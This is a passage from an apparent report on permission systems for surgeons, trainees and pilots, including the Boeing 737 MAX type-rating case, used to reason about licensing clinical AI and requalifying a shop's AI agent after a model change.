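Regulators allow bundles but don't let hospitals assume that an applicant is competent in everything a bundle contains. The Joint Commission's *Privileging Process* requires a hospital that uses a bundle to specify every activity in it and evaluate the applicant's training and current competence for each. The applicant must be able to decline items, and the hospital must remove any that she isn't competent to perform. CMS adds that a standard list should contain only what most clinicians in the category can do. Credentialing Resource Center's *CMS releases guidance on hospital privileging* cites Carol Cairns,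 a consultant who argued that core privileging meets the federal rules as long as medical leaders assess each person independently.

A bundle shortens the application form, but the committee is still supposed to judge each item separately. With 30 items and a good reference in front of it, the committee may well make a single judgement about the applicant and approve or reject all the items together.

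Medicare has recently moved towards explicit permissions. Since January 2026, hospitals have had to specify privileges for everyone who provides obstetric care, according to the accreditor ACHC (2025). Surgery already had such a rule. It ties privileges to each practitioner's competencies and requires a roster of who holds which privileges, according to the federal regulations as CustomsMobile reproduced them in February 2026. CMS also proposed a roster for obstetrics but dropped the proposal, according to the hospital association CHA (2025).

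### Clinicians with too few cases

Some clinicians do too little work at a hospital for it to judge their performance from its own data. A surgeon might only cover for colleagues on occasional nights, for example. The Joint Commission's *Ongoing Professional Practice Evaluation (OPPE)* lets the hospital add data from another Medicare-certified organisation where the clinician holds the same privileges, but the hospital must still collect its own.

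This is narrower than the partial pooling described earlier, because the borrowed cases come from the same person doing the same procedure elsewhere. It avoids differences between procedures, but still depends on the two hospitals having similar patients, equipment and support staff. Vargas advises hospitals to check that the outside data are relevant, timely and accurate.

Medicare goes further for telemedicine. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) lets a hospital rely on the credentialing and privileging decisions of a company that supplies remote doctors, if a written agreement holds the company to Medicare's requirements. The hospital then relies on the company's judgement as well as data. A business that accepts a software supplier's assurance about an agent does much the same, often without equivalent rules behind the assurance.

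### Colonoscopy and the moving threshold

For some procedures, specialists publish the number of cases a doctor should complete before anyone judges her competence. The American Society for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy set the figure for colonoscopy at 100 in the 1990s, raised it to 140 in the early 2000s and had reached 275 by 2017. The last increase followed research that measured trainees' skills directly. *Training to Competency in Colonoscopy* (Sedlack, 2011) found that trainees at the Mayo Clinic met Sedlack's standards after about 275 examinations on average.

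The body that accredits American residencies requires general surgeons to complete 50 colonoscopies in training, less than a fifth of the figure for gastroenterologists. Each specialty also has a commercial interest in the threshold hospitals set, since a high one keeps competitors out and a low one lets new surgeons in. Because people learn at different speeds, a threshold based on an average admits some doctors too early and holds others back.

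Specialists therefore also measure results. One measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of screening patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a common type of precancerous growth. American specialist societies raised their minimum from 25% to 35% in 2024. Adenomas are common enough that the rate is informative after a modest number of examinations. After 275 screening examinations, a doctor whose observed rate is 35% probably has a true rate within six percentage points of that.

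Rare injuries are much harder to assess. If she has done 275 colonoscopies without puncturing the bowel, the upper bound on her puncture rate is 1.1%, about ten times the accepted maximum of one in 1,000 for screening. The shop could therefore count wrongful closures and also measure something its agent does often, such as confirming a customer's identity before closing an account. The second measure is useful only if it predicts wrongful closures, and the shop would have to check that it does.

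### Degrees of permission for trainees

After an initial period of proctoring, a surgeon either holds a privilege or doesn't, whereas a trainee's permission comes in degrees. In 2005 Olle ten Cate, a Dutch researcher in medical education, proposed organising training around entrustable professional activities. Each is a unit of work, such as assessing and treating a patient with a hernia, that supervisors can hand over once the trainee has shown the necessary competence.

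The usual scale has five levels. At first the trainee may only observe. She then does the work with a supervisor in the room, and later with one who can arrive quickly. At the fourth level she works unsupervised, and at the fifth she supervises others. She has a separate level for each activity, so she could treat appendicitis with a supervisor down the corridor while still needing one beside her for bowel surgery. The American Board of Surgery introduced 18 of these activities for general surgery in 2023.

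In the same way, the shop could apply the autonomy scale that Feng, McDonald and Zhang proposed for AI agents, raising its agent's level for small refunds but not for account closures.

Ten Cate also distinguishes ad hoc decisions from summative ones. In an ad hoc decision, supervisors give a trainee permission for one task, such as tonight's appendix operation, taking into account the patient, the hour and how busy they are. The results accumulate as evidence for a summative decision, which gives the trainee standing permission for that class of task.

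Supervisors consider more than competence. In *The Ingredients of a Rich Entrustment Decision* (2020), ten Cate and Chen list capability, integrity, reliability, humility and agency. Humility includes recognising one's limits and asking for help, and agency means taking the initiative. Capability can differ a lot between activities, but a supervisor who catches a trainee hiding a mistake will probably trust her less with all of them, even though the levels are formally separate.

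### Whether the reviews find poor performers

Much of the available evidence concerns whether hospitals carry out the reviews at all, and many do them badly. In 2025 the Joint Commission recorded medical-staff failings in 973 of 2,076 hospital surveys. Vargas lists the ten requirements that hospitals most often failed, and the second, third and fourth concern ongoing evaluation. Surveyor (2025), a newsletter covering another accreditation programme, reports a 26% citation frequency for that programme's standard on ongoing evaluation.

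Inspectors found that some hospitals judged every specialty by the same data, such as length of stay, readmissions and how promptly doctors completed their records. It is hard to tell from these figures whether a radiologist reads scans correctly. Other hospitals relied on a department chief's opinion, or renewed privileges with no data in the file. Some focused evaluations were just as generic and never tested the specific privileges granted. Inspectors also found clinicians giving sedation and joint injections without the privileges to do so.

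These findings show that a detailed scheme of permissions is difficult to maintain, even with outside inspection. They don't show how many poor clinicians the reviews missed, because a hospital with bad files may have attentive colleagues who notice problems anyway. CMS is also changing how it checks the inspectors. Under a June 2026 rule, state officials will proctor accreditors' surveyors by accompanying them and watching them work, according to the Missouri Hospital Association's *CMS Finalizes Changes To Requirements for Accrediting Organizations* (2026).

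Even a conscientious hospital would have too few cases to judge a surgeon reliably. Suppose most surgeons have serious complications in 4% of hernia repairs, but one surgeon has them in 8%. She does 25 repairs in six months. If the hospital investigates anyone with three or more complications in that time, it has a 32% chance of investigating her. It would also investigate 8% of the ordinary surgeons, and they might easily outnumber the poor performers under investigation. If it instead waits two years and investigates anyone with eight or more complications in 100 cases, the chance of investigating her rises to 55% and the false alarm rate falls to 5%, but she will have operated on 100 people by then.

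*Public Reporting of Surgeon Outcomes* (Walker, Neuburger and colleagues, 2013) found this problem in English data. It concluded that many surgeons did too few of certain operations each year for death rates to identify poor performers reliably, and warned that the lack of a warning signal could create false complacency. Reviewers can partly compensate by studying individual cases in detail, but this relies on the subjective judgements that accreditors criticise.

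### Proposals to license clinical AI

Bressman, Shachar and Stern propose adapting this system to AI in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025). The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks. A generative model can work across many areas of medicine, which makes it hard to approve as a device with one defined use. Congress was also considering the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, which would let AI systems prescribe drugs without human sign-off. Blumenthal and Patel had similarly argued in *The Regulation of Clinical Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that generative AI needs oversight more like a clinician's than a device's.

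Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* sets out how each part of a clinician's licence might translate.

| Stage | Human clinician | Clinical AI under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Degree, national examinations and supervised training | Tests of defined competencies, then a supervised pilot at an accredited centre |
| Scope of practice | Approved services, patients and degree of autonomy | Approved functions, patients and degree of autonomy |
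| Hospital permission | Privileges for specific procedures | Local privileges within the licensed scope |
| Continuing checks | Continuing education and periodic assessments | Updated benchmarks every year and reports of clinical performance |
| Discipline | Fines, retraining, or loss of licence | Probation, required patches, or loss of licence |

CHLPI's *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead* explains that the developer would obtain a licence for the base model. The licensing authority would specify the model's scope of practice and its minimum performance within that scope. The licensed model would still need each hospital's permission for each function. A hospital could let it interpret images but not choose antibiotic doses, and could withdraw permission for a function if local results were poor.

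Medical Dialogues' *From Software to Practitioner* reports that the supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for restricted or high-risk functions, while developers would take responsibility for lower-risk functions over which a model had some autonomy. This would give developers a reason to be careful about which functions they put forward for autonomous use.

Bergman, Emanuel and Wachter support licensing and, according to Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent*, consider it particularly important for systems that set their own goals and carry out tasks without supervision. Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025), in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, are more cautious. They expect that a central regulator would still have to assess each model's potential for harm before deployment, question whether licensing bodies could acquire the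 expertise, and regard responsibility for an AI's mistakes as unresolved. These are opinion articles about a system that doesn't yet exist, although Utah is testing limited autonomous prescribing.

### Where an AI differs from a surgeon

A poor surgeon harms only her own patients, but if 1,000 hospitals run the same model, a mistake in how it interprets a kidney test can affect patients at all of them on the same day. Checking with a second copy of the model can't replace a second doctor's opinion, because the copy will probably make the same mistake. A licensing board would need the power to suspend a model everywhere at once, and hospitals would need enough staff to carry on without it.

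Copying does help with the problem of small numbers. If each of those hospitals had one suitable case a month, together they would collect 1,000 cases monthly. A surgeon who operates 300 times a year would need more than three years to reach that number. If the cases were independent and none had an error, the upper bound on the error rate would be 0.3%. But hospitals differ in their patients, record systems and instructions to the model, so it would be sensible to insist on local data here too, as the Joint Commission does.

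Updates are harder to fit into the system. A hospital can assume that a surgeon it approved on Friday is the same person on Monday, but a developer can replace a model over the weekend. With annual benchmarks, a changed model could treat patients for most of a year before anyone retested it. Hospitals could instead treat each substantial update as a request for new privileges. Like the shop, they could first run settled cases through the new version, which would be much quicker than proctoring a person.

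A surgeon also has a reason to turn down an operation she isn't sure she can do, because she has spent more than a decade qualifying and the Data Bank lets her next employer see whether she has lost privileges. A model has no career to protect, so the incentive has to work through its developer, who loses revenue if hospitals withdraw permission but isn't there when the model either proceeds or requests help. However, a hospital can block a model's access to functions outside its privileges, a safeguard the surgeon's roster lacks.

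A surgeon's licence and board certificate rest on years of treating patients under supervision as well as on examinations. An examination covers only a sample of what she needs to know, but hospitals can infer more from a pass because she also has that experience. A model can pass the same examination without it, and abilities that usually go together in a doctor may not go together in a model. Until researchers establish which ones do, a licensing board has little basis for giving an AI core privileges and would have to test each function separately.

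## Aviation: when a pilot needs a new rating for a new aircraft

A pilot's permissions come from a national regulator, which in the United States is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and they are valid at every airport in the country, whereas a surgeon who moves to another hospital has to apply for privileges again. But a pilot's permissions cover only certain aircraft. When a manufacturer brings out a new model, the FAA has to judge how much of a pilot's skill on older models will carry over. Its procedure is close to an experiment on transfer, because pilots who know one aircraft fly the other without being trained on it.

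### The layers of a pilot's authority

A pilot's certificate determines what kind of flying she may do. *Certificates and ratings issued under this part*, in the federal government's online regulations (eCFR), lists six grades of certificate, from student pilot to airline transport pilot. A private pilot may take friends flying but can't charge them. A commercial pilot can fly for pay, and an airline captain needs the airline transport certificate.

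Ratings limit a pilot's certificate to certain aircraft. The broadest rating is for a category, such as airplane, glider or rotorcraft. Airplanes divide into four classes, by whether they have one engine or several and whether they operate from land or water. A type rating covers a single type of aircraft, such as the Boeing 737. An instrument rating lets a pilot fly in cloud, where she can't see the horizon.

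Instructors grant smaller permissions by signing an endorsement in the pilot's logbook. Under section 61.31 of the eCFR, *Type rating requirements, additional training, and authorization requirements*, she needs one to command, for example, an airplane with a tailwheel or an engine of more than 200 horsepower. Each endorsement covers a feature, so one earned in a small tailwheel trainer is also valid for other tailwheel airplanes in the class she is rated to fly. The shop could likewise require its agent to qualify once on gift cards, and have that qualification cover every class of decision that involves them.

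Medical requirements apply to a pilot whatever aircraft she flies. An airline captain must pass a medical examination every year, or every six months from the age of 40. If she loses her medical certificate, she can no longer fly as captain in any type. Between examinations, she must ground herself if she knows of a condition that makes her unfit. There is a similar case for judging an agent's conduct as a whole, although an agent that has become unreliable may not notice or report the problem.

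### Which aircraft need a type rating

A pilot in command needs a type rating for any jet, any aircraft with a maximum takeoff weight above 12,500 pounds (except balloons and airships), and any powered-lift aircraft, which takes off like a helicopter and cruises like an airplane. The FAA can also require one for other aircraft. For everything else, the pilot's class rating and endorsements are enough. Someone who learned to fly in a Cessna 172 may legally fly a Piper Archer she has never been in, though the rental company will probably require a flight with an instructor first.

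General skill is a reasonable basis for permission to fly light airplanes because they mostly fly alike, are slow enough to give a pilot time to correct mistakes, and carry few people. A separate test for each of the many models would cost a lot and prevent few accidents. A jet's speed gives its pilot less time to think, and the right response to an engine fire or a loss of cabin pressure depends on how that type's systems work. Experience in other aircraft is therefore more likely to mislead her, and the harm if it does is greater.

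Powered-lift aircraft illustrate the first of these reasons on its own. The FAA does not divide them into classes, because their configurations, controls and behaviour differ too much between designs. It requires a type rating for each of them, whatever its weight. The regulations also require model-specific training for aircraft with simplified flight controls. Such aircraft should be easy to fly, but a pilot who knows how the automation behaves in one may not know how it behaves in another.

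The weight limit is a cruder test. The Beechcraft King Air 200, a twin-engine turboprop, has a maximum takeoff weight of exactly 12,500 pounds and needs no type rating, while the similar but heavier King Air 350 does. A fixed limit, such as one allowing refunds under $100, is easy to enforce, but two aircraft on opposite sides of it may be more alike than two on the same side. The FAA can correct for this by requiring special training for a particular light aircraft. It did so in 2008 for the Mitsubishi MU-2, a fast turboprop with unusual handling, after a series of fatal accidents.

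### Staying current

Certificates and type ratings don't expire, but the right to use them lapses without practice. Section 61.57, reproduced in eCFR's *Recent flight experience*, lets a pilot carry passengers only if she has made three takeoffs and three landings in the past 90 days. She must have made them in an aircraft of the same category and class as the one she will fly, and of the same type if a type rating is required. To carry passengers at night, she must have made them at night. If she hasn't made enough, she can usually make the rest without passengers.

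To fly in cloud, she must have flown six instrument approaches and practised holding patterns and tracking a course in the past six months, but she can do this in any airplane. Approaches in a single-engine Cessna count towards flying a jet in cloud, even though landings in the Cessna don't count towards landing the jet. The FAA evidently expects instrument skill to carry over between airplanes better than landing skill does. If she stays out of practice for more than another six months, she has to pass a check with an examiner or instructor.

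Three landings provide as little evidence of a pilot's skill as a few proctored cases do of a surgeon's. But the pilot has already passed a test, so the landing requirement only has to guard against her skill fading.

Every pilot also needs a flight review with an instructor every 24 months, in any aircraft for which she holds a rating, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2022). Section 61.58 sets a stricter rule for jets and aircraft that require two pilots. *Pilot-in-Command Proficiency Check for Multi-Crew and Turbojet Aircraft*, from the flight-training company Angle of Attack, explains that the pilot must pass a proficiency check every 12 months in any aircraft of this kind, and one every 24 months in the type she commands. If she flies two types of jet, she can alternate between them and take one check a year. With three types, she needs three checks every two years.

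These rules treat part of a jet pilot's skill as general and part as specific to the type, and they require more frequent tests of the general part. An organisation could do the same with an agent by checking a sample of all its work every week and a larger sample from each class every few months. Airlines have their own rules. Charter companies follow a similar principle, with a yearly competency check for each pilot. Under the eCFR, the check applies to the class of aircraft for single-engine propeller airplanes and to the type for anything else.

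Until 2012, pilots of jets certified for a single pilot did not need the section 61.58 check. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, explained that highly experienced professional crews flew nearly all two-pilot jets and already had to take the check, so it made little sense to exempt less experienced pilots flying alone.

A check can also depend on who else is in the cockpit. The Eclipse 500, a small jet, has one type rating for flying alone and another for flying with a co-pilot. The FAA's *Pilot-in-Command Proficiency Checks in Accordance with § 61.58* (2012) lets a pilot with both ratings take the check either way, but recommends taking it the way she normally flies. Likewise, an agent's record from when an employee reviewed its decisions is weaker evidence of how it will perform alone, particularly if the employee quietly corrected some of them.

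### How the FAA compares two aircraft

For large aircraft, the FAA sets up a Flight Standardization Board of its own staff to decide which type rating and how much training pilots need. FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025), the latest in the AC 120-53 series of guidance documents, gives the current procedure. The manufacturer names a base aircraft, which pilots already know, and a candidate, the new one. The manufacturer then lists the differences between them and proposes a level of training, from A to E, for each difference.

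| Level | Training | Check afterwards | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reading a bulletin or handout | None at the time | A radio panel in a different place |
| B | A lecture, video or computer course | Oral or written test | A functionally similar system whose differences need emphasis |
| C | Practice on a device that reproduces a system | Test on such a device | A different flight management system |
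| D | Practice of whole manoeuvres in real time on a training device | Partial proficiency check | A speedbrake with variable positions |
| E | Practice in a high-grade full flight simulator or the aircraft | Full proficiency check | Major differences in handling |

The levels for training and checking can differ, so a pilot might practise on a training device and then need no immediate test. Two variants on the same design approval share a type rating if no difference between them requires more than level D training. Level E usually means a separate rating. Two aircraft from the same manufacturer with separate approvals can have ratings "in common", so a pilot qualified on one needs only a short course and check for the other.

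The board decides on some slight changes by analysis alone. In 2018, for example, it analysed a 737-800 converted to carry freight and found it functionally equivalent to the passenger version, according to the FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Report* on the 737. For larger changes, it uses up to six tests.

Test T1 is used when the manufacturer expects only level A or B differences. Pilots who know the base aircraft first take a flight check in it to show how well they normally fly, then take a check in the candidate with no training for it. Where the differences may be greater, test T2 compares how the two aircraft handle. Pilots fly selected manoeuvres in the base aircraft and repeat them in the candidate, again without training. A safety pilot may run checklists and make routine calls but can't help with the handling. If the pilots fail, the candidate gets level E and usually a rating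 of its own.

If they pass, T3 tests the training course. Pilots take the manufacturer's proposed course and a flight check, then fly realistic routes with ordinary weather and air traffic control. The FAA includes the realistic flights because a check samples a pilot's skill in a limited and highly structured setting. T5 validates the full course for an aircraft that needs its own rating. Manufacturers use T4 if they want to relax the rules on recent practice, and T6 determines whether landings in one aircraft can count towards another.

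These tests measure transfer directly, which hospitals rarely try to do, but they involve few pilots. The FAA and the manufacturer agree on the number. If six pilots took part and all passed, the 95% upper bound on the share of pilots who would fail would still be 39%. The manufacturer also chooses the base aircraft, lists the differences and proposes how to interpret the results, so the board depends heavily on the manufacturer's candour.

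Skills can also transfer better in one direction than the other. The FAA's sample table gives separate levels for moving from one aircraft to another and for moving back. A pilot used to an automatic warning may need more training for an aircraft without it than a pilot going the other way.

### One rating for the Boeing 757 and 767

Boeing developed the 757 and 767 together, and the FAA approved both in 1982. The 757 has one aisle and the 767 has two, and a 767-300ER can take off at over 400,000 pounds, compared with about 255,000 for a 757-200. But Boeing gave them nearly the same cockpit, and the two planes share a common type rating.

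In 2000, a pilot who had just earned the shared rating for the Boeing 757 and 767 wrote for AOPA that the two aircraft had extremely similar systems and operating procedures despite their difference in size. Pilots learn the differences in a separate course. The hydraulic systems of the 757-200 and 767-200, for example, differ at level B, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2007), so a pilot can learn them in a classroom. When Boeing later changed the displays and switch positions on the 767-400, the FAA still gave pilots credit for their experience on earlier 767s. The FAA also lets landings in an Airbus A320, A330 or A340 count towards recent practice in the other two, because the aircraft handle alike.

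Pilots can move easily between these aircraft partly because the makers wanted them to. An airline saves a lot of money if the same pilots can fly both, so Boeing had a reason to put switches in the same places. A business could similarly ask its software suppliers to keep tools' names and behaviour the same from one version to the next. But it can't assume that two classes of decision are alike merely because both involve customers' orders.

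### When experience misleads

Experience on one aircraft can make a pilot worse at flying another. Psychologists call this negative transfer, and it is most likely when two situations look alike but need different responses.

An attitude indicator shows whether an aircraft is banking. The Western version tilts the horizon behind a level aircraft symbol, while the version on many Soviet aircraft tilts the symbol against a level horizon. A pilot who reads one as if it were the other may roll the wrong way. In 2008, an Aeroflot Boeing 737 rolled to the left and crashed near Perm in Russia, killing all 88 people on board. Investigators found that the crew had become disoriented, partly because of their earlier experience on Soviet aircraft and poor training on the Western instrument. Other factors in the crash were uneven engine thrust and alcohol in the captain's body.

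A shared rating does not prevent pilots from misapplying what they know about one aircraft to another. In January 1989, a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland 737-400, and smoke entered the cockpit. The captain suspected the right engine, partly because it supplied most of the cabin's air on earlier aircraft he knew. The 737-400 mixed air from both engines. When the crew reduced power on the right engine, the smoke and shaking seemed to ease, so they shut that engine down. The damaged left engine failed as they approached the airport, and the aircraft crashed near Kegworth, killing 47 of the 126 people on board.

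A second habit, ignoring the vibration gauges, made things worse. Many pilots had learned it on older aircraft, where the gauges were unreliable. On the 737-400 the gauges were accurate, and they showed high vibration in the left engine. The two pilots had only 76 hours on the new variant between them. They had moved to it after a short course with no simulator session, because Britain had no 737-400 simulator.

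The crew's experience gave them a reason to be confident in the wrong answer, which a beginner would not have had. An agent that has handled 2,000 refunds correctly may make the same kind of mistake if the shop shortens its returns period from 30 days to 14 but leaves examples of the old rule in the agent's memory. The overlap with its previous work makes the mistake more likely and harder for a reviewer to notice. When FAA boards allow simplified devices for level D training, they accordingly require that the simplification not teach pilots anything wrong.

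### The Boeing 737 MAX

One type rating covers every 737, from the 737-100 of the 1960s to the MAX, according to the FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Report*. Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 to compete with a more efficient Airbus. The MAX's larger engines sat further forward and higher on the wing, which made the nose rise too readily in some steep manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push it down, without a command from the pilots.

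Boeing wanted airlines to move pilots from the previous generation of 737s to the MAX with only level B training, which meant a computer course and no simulator. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. In early 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The FAA staff who set pilot training still believed that MCAS worked only in rare high-speed manoeuvres. They agreed that Boeing could leave it out of the pilots' manual, and in August 2016 they provisionally settled on level B.

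That November, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX saw MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator. He did not tell the FAA staff, and their 2017 report on pilot training did not mention MCAS. The MAX entered service in May 2017. Most pilots who moved to it from older 737s took a few hours' course on a tablet or computer and had never heard of MCAS.

On October 28, 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX repeatedly triggered MCAS. An off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit helped the crew realise they should cut power to the motor that moved the tail, and they landed safely. The next morning, a different crew took the same aircraft out of Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing then told airlines about MCAS, and the FAA ordered that pilots receive instructions for dealing with it. In December,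 an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but the FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

On March 10, 2019, another faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The crew cut power to the motor, as the new instructions required, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't move the tail by hand. They restored power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died, and regulators around the world grounded the MAX.

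Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, including MCAS's dependence on a single sensor, its absence from manuals and training, a wrongly calibrated replacement sensor and mistaken assumptions about how pilots would respond. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, those assumptions were mistaken because Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to MCAS by moving the tail in a simulator, without the other warnings that a failed sensor would set off at the same time. A committee of the US House of Representatives blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and concealment, and the FAA's weak oversight. In 2021, Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge and admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted the only one of the two to stand trial.

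The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. Boeing had changed MCAS to compare readings from two sensors, to act only once each time the nose rose too high, and never to push harder than a pilot could counter with the control column. Every pilot also had to complete simulator training that included an MCAS activation and adjusting the horizontal stabilizer by hand. The MAX kept the same type rating as the older 737s.

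### How far the classification was at fault

The software's design was the most important cause of the crashes. With the redesigned software, one bad sensor could not have set off repeated nose-down commands, even if pilots had taken only the original computer course. A separate rating alone would not have prevented the crashes. It would have given pilots more simulator hours, but Boeing supplied the information for the course, and a longer course that omitted MCAS would have left them just as surprised.

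Disclosure mattered too, but the crew in the Ethiopian crash had been told about MCAS and still couldn't save the aircraft. If the board had known before the MAX entered service how MCAS behaved at low speed, it would probably have asked for simulator sessions on MCAS failures, and watching ordinary pilots struggle might have exposed the design flaw. The level B decision therefore removed a chance to find it.

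The classification system's incentives also contributed. Boeing stood to save a large amount of money if pilots needed only level B training instead of simulator training, so its staff had a strong reason to make differences look small. The board tested the differences Boeing had listed and had no reliable way to find any that Boeing had left out.

The current guidance addresses these weaknesses. Under it, manufacturers should tell the board about any system that operates a function critical to control or changes the flight path without a pilot's command. They should also justify their assumptions about how quickly pilots will respond to failures. The FAA wants a base aircraft that lets the board assess all the changes over a design's lifetime, since small changes can add up to a large one. For passenger jets with 30 or more seats, the test pilots now include airline pilots with varying levels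 of experience. FLYING's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations* traces this change to the law that Congress passed after the MAX crashes.

### Requalifying an agent after a change of model

In these cases the same pilot moves to a different aircraft, but when a supplier replaces the model behind the shop's agent, the decision-maker itself changes, so the shop has even less reason to assume that the old record applies. The shop could still follow the FAA's procedure, starting with a base for comparison. This should be the version whose checked decisions justified the permission, even if there have been several updates since. Five updates that each altered 2% of decisions could together alter almost 10%, which the shop could miss if it compared each version only with the one before.

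The shop would next ask the supplier for a list of differences, particularly anything the new version does without being told to, such as retrying a failed payment or saving customers' details to memory. The list will be less complete than Boeing's could have been, because an aircraft manufacturer knows which parts it has changed, whereas a developer that retrains a model can't list every resulting change in its behaviour. The shop therefore has to rely more on its own tests.

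A first test would correspond to T1 and T2. The shop would run the same settled requests through both versions with the same instructions. It would compare the results case by case, because two versions that each got 97 of 100 closures right could have made their mistakes on six different accounts. The requests should include failures that are rare in normal work, such as a payment system returning contradictory messages, because Boeing's tests left out the confusion a real sensor fault would cause.

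If the new version needs different instructions, the shop should write them and test again, as in T3, ending with live requests that an employee approves one by one. The results may differ between classes, so refunds might need only a note in the log while closures go back to full approval until the new version has its own record. If the differences are large in every class, the shop has a new agent and should start from the beginning.

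The staff may need differences training as well. Suppose the old model wrote "please check" whenever it was unsure, and employees learned to approve everything else quickly. If the new model sounds equally confident about everything, they will approve its mistakes out of habit. Employees should see examples of its errors before they review its work.

Someone also has to decide how much retesting a change needs. The supplier would like to call its new model a drop-in replacement, and the manager whose team would have to check another 299 closures has a reason to agree. The shop should give the decision to someone whose own budget and staff won't be used for the retest, and who can keep the old version running until the retest is finished.

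## Studies of human experts: does skill in one task predict another?

Hospitals and aviation regulators rely partly on judgement when they decide how far to extend a person's permission. Researchers have measured whether people who do well at one task also do well at another. They usually report a correlation, which is 1 if scores on the two tasks rise and fall exactly together and 0 if one score doesn't help predict the other. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for, which is 9% for a correlation of 0.3.

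These correlations compare people with each other, whereas the online shop has a single agent and wants to know its error rate. If every doctor at a clinic treats 99% of ear infections and 99% of sprained ankles correctly, the small differences between them will be mostly luck, so the correlation between the two tasks will be close to zero. Yet any of the doctors could safely do both. A low correlation means that records on one task are a poor guide to who will do badly at the other. It is not in itself a reason to refuse permission.

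### Diagnosis from one patient to the next

In the 1970s, Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka watched experienced doctors work through simulated cases, some with actors playing the patients. They were looking for a general problem-solving skill that the best diagnosticians had more of. But *Medical Problem Solving* (1978) reported that doctors whom colleagues considered outstanding used much the same method as the others, forming a few hypotheses early and then gathering evidence to test them. How well a doctor did varied a lot from case to case, which researchers call case specificity.

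In *Knowledge and clinical problem-solving*, Norman, Tugwell and colleagues report that studies consistently find very low correlations, typically between 0.1 and 0.3, between performance on one case and performance on another. The usual explanation is that a doctor who knows a lot about hearts may know little about kidneys, and a good method of reasoning doesn't make up for the missing knowledge.

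*How specific is case specificity?* (2006) complicates this explanation. It analyses three examinations that the Medical Council of Canada gave to 6,342 graduating medical students, in which each case could have several questions. Some of the variation in scores didn't reflect consistent differences between students. About 80% of that variation was between questions about the same case, and the rest was between cases. For example, a student might recognise a heart attack but choose the wrong drug. These were written examinations for new graduates, so the split could be different for experienced doctors with real patients.

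The agent's skill could vary in the same way within each of the shop's decision classes. To close an account, the agent has to confirm who is asking, look for unpaid orders and decide what happens to any gift-card balance. It could do the first step perfectly and often get the last one wrong. If staff record which step failed, the shop may be able to let the agent do part of the work.

Low correlations can also come from poor measurement. Kreiter and Bergus raise this possibility in *Case Specificity* by comparing clinical skill with thumb length, which is much easier to measure precisely. Suppose doctors' true skills at two kinds of case have a correlation of 0.7, but a score on any one case is mostly luck, with a reliability (the correlation between two equivalent measurements of the same thing) of 0.3. The correlation between the scores will be only 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and a researcher who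 saw that might conclude that the skills were almost unrelated.

### Averages over many cases

Luck on individual cases partly cancels out in an average. If the correlation between any two cases is *r*, the correlation between average scores on two separate sets of *k* similar cases is *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). If *r* is 0.2, the correlation between the averages is 0.71 for sets of 10 cases, 0.8 for sets of 16 and 0.9 for sets of 36. An examination with enough cases can therefore measure a doctor's general ability fairly well, even though her score on one case hardly predicts her score on the next. Real examinations may still be less reliable than this, and the examinations in the Canadian study had an estimated reliability of between 0.54 and 0.58.

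A reliable average of a doctor's past scores predicts her average over a year of similar patients much better than it predicts her score on a single case. However many cases she has completed, the correlation between her average and her score on one new case can't exceed the square root of *r*, which is 0.45 when *r* is 0.2.

The formula also assumes that both sets of cases come from the same mix. Thirty-six heart cases would give a good estimate of a doctor's skill with heart cases, but adding 100 more would not make it an estimate of her skill with kidney cases.

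### Surgeons who work at two hospitals

*The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (Huckman and Pisano, 2006) tested whether heart surgeons' practice at one hospital improves their results at another. In an average quarter in 1994 and 1995, about 30% of heart surgeons in Pennsylvania operated at more than one hospital, which made it possible to compare the same surgeon's results in different hospitals at about the same time. The earlier working paper, *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance* (2003), used records of more than 38,000 bypass operations, which route blood around a blocked heart artery, by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals. The outcome was death in hospital, adjusted for how ill the patients were.

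Patients were less likely to die when their surgeon had operated more often at that hospital in the previous quarter. About 18 more operations there (one standard deviation) were associated with a risk of death 0.34 percentage points lower, compared with a typical risk of 1.8%. About 10 more operations at other hospitals (also one standard deviation) were associated with a reduction of only 0.01 points, which could easily have been chance.

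Huckman and Pisano give several examples of surgeons, chosen because their results differed starkly between hospitals. One surgeon lost one patient in 143 operations at his main hospital and five in 74 at another. After adjusting for how ill the patients were, his death rate was still five times as high at the second hospital.

One likely reason is that the nurses, anaesthetists and technicians belong to the hospital, and a surgeon works better with a team she knows. Another is that a surgeon who brings in a lot of business may get the best staff. When the researchers allowed for each surgeon's share of the hospital's bypass work, the evidence that practice counted for more at the same hospital weakened. A gap that large would then arise by chance 13% of the time, instead of 3%. Good results may also attract patients. The researchers used the previous quarter's operations to reduce this problem,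 but a surgeon whose results were always good would have been busy in that quarter too.

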